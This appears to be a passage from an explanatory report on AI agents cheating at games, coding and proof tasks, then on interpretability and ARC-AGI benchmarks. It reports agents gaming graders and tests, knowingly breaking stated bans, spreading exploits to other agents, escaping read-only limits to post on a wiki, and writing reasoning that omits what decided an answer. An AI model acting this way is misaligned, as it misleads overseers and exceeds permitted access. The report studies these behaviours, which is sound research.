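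They tested 12 models on 21 games. For six of the models, the table shows how often a run of three games included each kind of cheating, and how often the model won games in which it didn't cheat.

| Model | Solution file | Bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Altering opponent's input | Average | Honest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% | 8.5% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% | 40% |
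| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% | 20.2% | 56% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% | 25.9% | 57% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% | 28.5% | 51% |

How often a model uses one shortcut is a poor predictor of how often it will use another. Skill at the games is a poor predictor too, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won almost equally often without cheating.

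Five models also played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the puzzle got harder. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding exploits reduced it further, though not to zero. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when threatened.

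In the mildest version of this test, the instructions contained only the rules of the game. They could reasonably be interpreted as allowing a model to read any file it found, so the cheating that continued under an explicit ban is better evidence of rule-breaking.

Three of the models also played series of ten Wordle games in which they could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call cheating "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the models remembered where the answer was, so cheating took less effort.

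### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that can see other agents' work doesn't have to discover a shortcut itself. In September 2026 Google DeepMind described an experiment in which 100 agents, all running its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, worked together on 71 mathematical conjectures. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Their instructions required genuine proofs and ruled out credit for any attempt to bypass the check. Every proof that passed went into a library all the agents could read. The researchers had set out to study collaboration, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026).

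After 57 minutes, the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then a fault in the grading program kept cutting off a formula that one agent had submitted. The agent worked around the fault and then noticed a more serious gap, which let agents make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols without changing its text. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

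*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) lists the roles the researchers identified among the 100 agents. Nine used the exploit readily, and five more did so after hesitating. Another 24 objected by warning others, filing bug reports and suggesting repairs, and one of them stopped proving theorems in protest. Nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints. The other 62 never noticed the exploit, because the problems ran out so quickly. This single run can't show how likely such an outbreak is, but the agents behaved very differently even though they all ran the same model under the same ban.

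Clark also reports an incident that was not a planned experiment. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were looking up information on the web with read-only permission. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where they left about 18,000 messages sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with programming problems, run to find out what makes cheating spread. One test in each problem required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the table combines results for this model from several of them.

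| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when they learned that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as a kind of permission. But a teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that it can't pass honestly, which would explain why so many agents copied rejected cheats.

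Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39 and 32 per cent). The model's weights never changed, so the effect came from the text in its context.

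Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In one experiment, agents cheated after a warning in 20 per cent of cases when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, and in 82 per cent when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the second, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the problem. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

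### Current rates by model

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. It covers 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker therefore counts reckless actions as well as tricks that fool a scorer. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

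| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

More capable models do not always cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, has the lowest rate of cheating, and Gemini 4 Neon cheats far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's previous generation.

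Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model AISI examined in cybersecurity exercises sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). With 475 runs per model, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, whose rates were between 11.4 and 14.1 per cent. AISI thinks that how developers train a model strongly influences its rate. It treats its figures as minimums because the program that looks for cheating may miss some.

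### Misreading the task

Language models sometimes appear to cheat, or to behave well, because they have misunderstood the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny games from 2017 for testing reinforcement-learning agents, into text for language models. Several of these games have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The prompt showed the grid and the possible actions but did not state the goal.

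In a game called Boat Race, the agent is meant to follow arrows around a circuit and earns reward for stepping onto the arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini ended up going back and forth between two cells, and carried on after noting this in its reasoning. This looks like the CoastRunners loop, but it earned GPT-5-mini an average observed reward of only 9.4, compared with 24.1 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. A model that understood the reward and tried to maximise it would have done better by racing.

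A sibling model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, had an average hidden reward of −9.1. When the researchers told it to complete laps, the average rose to 22.0, still far below the 48.4 that the Thinking model reached without being told. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions were not the main problem. But the Instruct model's observed reward was low too, at 6.8, so the remaining gap could be due to clumsy play instead of cheating.

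Another of the games tests whether an agent resists interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well, but only because it mistook the tile that shuts the agent down for an object to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had picked up the object. Anyone who looked only at the hidden reward would have thought the model accepted being switched off.

Telling models the rules can help estimate how much of their cheating comes from not knowing them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, their cheating rate was 33.0 per cent; some, for example, searched the web for published solutions. A detailed list of forbidden actions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5 per cent. So up to three-quarters of the cheating may have come from the lack of a clear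 rule, although the warning could also have deterred models that already knew they were cheating. Four models cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts.

Some of the GPT-4.1 agents in Vaid's experiments may also have misread the wrong answer as part of the specification. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated fell from 86 to 44 per cent. The same note lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna only from 95 to 81 per cent.

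### Knowing the rule and going ahead

Some agents state a rule and then break it, which misreading can't explain. AISI found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took the action. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions before carrying them out, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. The five hesitant agents in DeepMind's experiment also seem to have understood the ban. Clark reports that some agents decided the threatened penalty was a bluff after seeing invalid proofs pass, and that others gave up on honest work after repeatedly losing problems to agents that cheated.

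These cases don't show how often models knowingly break rules. In AISI's tests, models often wrote nothing about the cheating while doing it. When AISI asked them afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time, and sometimes seemed to believe it was allowed.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the model's reasoning included an explicit justification in 72 per cent of the cheating episodes, but many of these justifications presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero invented plausible results for a machine-learning task without training anything, and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". It evidently chose to skip the work, but that doesn't show that it considered the choice forbidden, and the prompt did not mention cheating. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect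 what led to its action.

### A habit that training rewarded

A model may also cheat because its training rewarded cheating. Thaman's benchmark tested 13 models on tasks, such as processing data or searching through logs, that they could solve either honestly or by taking shortcuts. Cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining, had a rate of only 0.6 per cent. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, whereas it trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning.

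The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, but Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining. The examples that V3 learned from may have taught it to work honestly, so reinforcement learning may not be the only reason for the difference. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Changes to the environment, such as removing files that the agent didn't need, cut cheating by 88 per cent, and the models solved as many tasks as before.

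In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained the models themselves, so they could test the role of training directly. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and received one file with the puzzle and another with the test. It could edit both files, so it could pass by solving the puzzle, changing it or disabling the test. The researchers trained eight models with rewards for passing the test, and only two learned to cheat.

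They then repeated the reinforcement learning after first training the models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 per cent of these contained cheating, since o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Several models that had not cheated before now learned to, and one of them, with seven billion parameters, cheated in 96 per cent of its final answers. If a model cheats in 1.2 per cent of its answers, about 18 per cent of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one cheat, so the algorithm has many chances to reinforce cheating. The seven-billion-parameter model almost always disabled the test, whereas a model that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the puzzle. The examples therefore seem to have taught a particular method as well as a tendency to cheat. One Llama model did not learn to cheat, even after training on the same examples.

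Çağatan and Zhao also trained small Qwen models on their gridworlds. The observed reward rose, but the hidden reward didn't improve and sometimes fell. They think this happened because the models were already competent enough to find a strategy that earned observed reward, and settled on it before discovering a safer one.

The evidence is less direct for the largest commercial models because outsiders can't repeat their training. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult repairs to well-known software, in an environment with the official fixes removed. Nearly all the models still searched the system for a fix, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" from training environments that had leaked the answers, rather than a sign of intelligence.

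Searches that find nothing look like a habit carried over from elsewhere, but Gui didn't examine the models' training, and an agent that reasons well might also search for an existing fix when it gets stuck. Some of the behaviour Gui rates as most serious, such as listing the installed software, can also be ordinary troubleshooting.

### Instructions and clues

All three explanations can apply to the same agent. Training may give it a tendency to look for shortcuts, a vague prompt may not make clear whether shortcuts are allowed, and on a hard problem the agent may use one even after stating that it shouldn't. Only the explanation from training applies to arcade agents. The NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels were never asked to fetch the amulet, so they couldn't have misread or defied that request.

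Arcade agents found loopholes by trial and error while training on the game itself, whereas language-model agents can find one in a newly written task within a single session, without any change to their weights. This takes a more flexible skill than learning to circle a lagoon in a boat-racing game, even if the inclination to use that skill is a habit.

Designers can now influence an agent by writing a sentence. Telling the Qwen model to complete laps made it race at least some of the time, while designers had no way to tell the CoastRunners boat the same thing. But agents respond to everything in the text, including clues about what a checker will accept. A sentence accurately describing how the tests worked led 30 of Vaid's 68 single agents to cheat, even though the same instructions banned cheating.

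## What can be read from inside large models

Since an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its action, researchers also look inside the network. Nanda and colleagues recovered nearly the whole calculation in a small network that adds modulo 113, and probes of AlphaZero detected many human chess concepts. A large language model is harder to study because it has many skills, and for most of them nobody knows a formula to look for.

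### A board recovered from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line, and trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was given as an arbitrary symbol for a tile, and the input did not describe the board, colours or rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. When the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one particular move of the four possible first moves, the error rate on unseen games was only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

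They then fitted probes to the network's activity to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Even an untrained network preserves some information about its input, so they fitted the same probes to one for comparison.

| Type of probe | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A flexible probe might work out the board by itself from a record of the moves, but then it should also have succeeded on the untrained network. It didn't, so the trained network contained the board in some form. As with AlphaZero, the probe alone couldn't show that the network used this information.

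To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe reported a different state for one tile, then let the network continue. If the network uses the board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 when the activity was left unaltered. On another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memory of particular boards could hardly explain this.

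The intervention shows that this information can control the output. It doesn't show how the network computes the board, or that using the board is its only way to produce a legal move. The researchers also had to repeat the alteration in several layers, because the network partly restored the original board after each change.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in an essentially nonlinear way. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as the network does, by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A disc is then black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one, and no weighted sum can express that condition. A linear probe for colours can still detect which tiles are occupied. About 47 per cent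 were, so guessing their colours would give an overall error of about 24 per cent, close to what Li and colleagues measured. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can recover the board even from a network with one layer.

### Local rules and underlying laws

A network could track the board without learning the rules of Othello as a person would write them down. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, reports evidence that the network updates the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. One rule might be that if a disc was just placed on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the disc on B4 has been flipped, which is often but not always true. A programmer would instead write one procedure that checks every line the same way. The post's best guess is that the network has only the local rules,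 but the evidence does not rule out a general procedure alongside them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict data accurately also learns the laws behind it. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. This should have been easy for a network that based its predictions on Newton's law of gravitation, but the transformer's answers were wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different incorrect law for each sample of solar systems.

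Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real board. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose probes had plenty of data to find the board. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network uses when it has to learn something new from little data. Their networks seemed to use whatever had helped them predict the next move. In both Othello and the orbits, learning to predict did not enable the networks to use the same knowledge for another purpose.

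### From features to graphs

Li and colleagues knew they were looking for a board, but nobody has a list of everything a language model represents, so researchers want to find its concepts without naming them first. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes concepts hard to find by examining single neurons. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each neuron helps represent more than one concept, but the pair of values identifies the concept as long as only one is present.

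To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network with many more units, called features, and penalise it for using many at once. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, the features read a layer's input and reproduce the output of the original neurons. In simplified form, training minimises

(original output − reconstruction)² + λ · (penalty for active features)

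where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. People then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. A label such as "Texas" is therefore an interpretation, and the features belong to an approximation of the model.

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the next token. Each feature contributes its activation times the weight of the connection to the feature it affects. If the "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to "Texas" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. The input to "Texas" is the sum of all such contributions.

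*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". A direct path also led from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

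The researchers also found that the model can choose a rhyme before it starts writing the line. They had assumed that it improvises rhymes when it reaches the end of a line. In a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Altering them there changed the last word of the second line, but altering them at other points had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

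### How the model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate an entry in a memorised addition table, which indicates that the sum ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 off is enough to select the right one. Here, the closest to 92 is 95.

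When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before. They point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through a separate process, and nothing in training forced the two to agree.

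The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore uses the same component for many kinds of addition, which is some evidence of a general skill. But the graphs did not show how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

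### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the features could replace the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model. With the best set of features, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. They then remove the less important parts of the graph, which typically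 leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into one figure for how much of a model people understand.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. They can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the word it came from. This is a serious gap, since a change in attention produced the sudden ability to copy text in the Pythia language models.

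Altering a feature in the original model is the main safeguard against misleading graphs. However, Lindsey and colleagues usually hold some of the activity fixed when they do this, which guarantees part of the agreement between the graph and the experiment. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, with positive and negative activations counted separately, roughly 90 per cent of neurons had one main job. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata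 had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

Part of the difference comes from better tools and part from what counts as a single job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". The order in which these appeared during training makes their connection clear, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call them unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on such judgements and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

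In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, added measurements from one model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they tested, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. This is more harmful than it sounds, because by the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, removing about 31 per cent of a model's parameters would raise the loss equally. AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. Another model could predict from a description, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy.

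Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme mostly supports Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

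The objection with the most data is about how many neurons a model needs. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation made of readable neurons could therefore be enormous even if most neurons have one main job, a claim inneratom-ai has not yet tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

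### Written and unwritten reasoning

A model's own account of its reasoning is not reliable enough to replace this work. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its reasoning. When it needed the square root of 64, the graph showed it computing the value it wrote down. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote down a value, but the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third case, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 4/5, or 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one.

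These prompts were artificial, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. A larger study at Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. A model's written reasoning can therefore include real steps but omit something that decided the answer.

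Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A method from July 2026, the Jacobian lens, recovers some of this unwritten reasoning. It estimates how a small change in a layer's activity h would affect the model's later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens ranks words by W·J·h, where J is the table of average effects and W converts the final layer's activity into scores for words. The top words are those the activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

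*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 counting to five. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed the activity linked to those words, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it had not before. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the result.

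The lens mostly finds concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic says the activity the lens reads plays no part in most of what a model does, such as producing grammatical sentences or recalling simple facts. A harmless-looking list of words from the lens is therefore weak evidence that nothing else influenced an answer.

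### What remains out of reach

Suppose a frontier model proves a theorem nobody expected it to prove. Researchers with access to its weights could check whether a particular idea was present at a given step, and whether altering it changed what the model wrote next. With luck, they could trace the main influences on a few important words. They could not fully explain how the model found the proof, show that it would use the same mechanism on a different theorem, or predict which theorem it could prove next. Nor could they use a graph of these influences to rule one out, because the graph might have missed it.

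Better tools could fill some of these gaps, starting with the missing explanation of attention. But even tools that work are hard to scale. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post by Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a proof may involve many thousands of words. AI agents can do some of this work, as they did when they described neurons for Tigges and colleagues.

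Automation won't make the explanation shorter. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, so describing each in ten words would take nearly three million words. The modular-addition network had a short explanation because its task, unlike writing an essay or a proof, follows one simple rule.

The lack of a short explanation is probably the hardest obstacle to a complete account of a large model. Two leading teams have turned to narrower goals. Google DeepMind's team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting and investigating unwanted behaviour. But a failure to find a short explanation doesn't prove that none exists. Reading the board from the Othello network seemed to require a complicated probe until researchers classified each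 disc as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

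## Whether surprising success shows general intelligence

Researchers can't yet tell from a large model's weights how far its abilities extend, so they judge this by how it performs on unfamiliar tasks. The meaning of the results depends on how general intelligence is defined. A system such as KataGo, the superhuman Go program, rates quite differently under two formal definitions.

### Two formal definitions

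In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as success across every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million.

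Only the reward counts, whatever mechanism earns it. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype test, but they acknowledge that making the definition practical is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in many environments but rejects giving simple ones more weight. Running a hospital would take an enormous program to describe, so it would get very little weight. An agent could fail at it, and at most other things people care about, with hardly any effect on its score.

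François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes account of the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience, and how much the test differs from what it has practised, which Chollet calls generalisation difficulty. In simplified form, each task contributes

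skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose an environment consists of Go games against a fixed opponent and takes 1,000 bits to describe. On Legg and Hutter's definition, winning every game adds at most 2^(−1000) to KataGo's score. Its network is useless in almost every other environment, so its total score is tiny. Within Go, however, KataGo ranks above every human, and the definition doesn't lower its score for the games it played before the test.

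Chollet's definition counts KataGo's 57 million self-play games as experience. If KataGo is 100 times as skilled as a beginner who has played 100 games, its ratio of skill to experience is 100/57,000,000. The beginner's is 1/100, which is 5,700 times higher. This calculation leaves out priors and generalisation difficulty. Including generalisation difficulty would lower KataGo's score further, because self-play had prepared it for nearly everything in ordinary games, though not for the cyclic attack.

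The calculation makes the beginner look more efficient than they are, because it leaves out their years of learning about shapes, rules and opponents, and the brain they inherited from evolution. Nobody knows how to quantify these advantages. Efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions, warns that those based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. Chollet's definition may instead be too narrow, because its tests may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

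### The ARC puzzles

The puzzles are the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet started in 2019. In the first version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules use only basic notions such as objects and symmetry. People take about 30 seconds per task on average. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. Making language models bigger barely raised scores. The Decoder reports that even GPT-4.5 reached only about 10 per cent, compared with over 95 per cent for people.

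Scores rose once models began to reason at length before answering. The best now reach 98.5 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025. But some of the rise may come from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, points out that a developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the series' usual colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show that it had memorised the answers.

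ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblance to existing games. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the 110 secret ones are harder and deliberately different.

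A level's score compares the number of actions a player takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a player who completes only the first three levels can score at most 6/15, or 40 per cent.

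The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median performance among those who completed it. "Humans can solve 100 per cent" therefore means only that some people solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public records that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

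At the launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5 per cent. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
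| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
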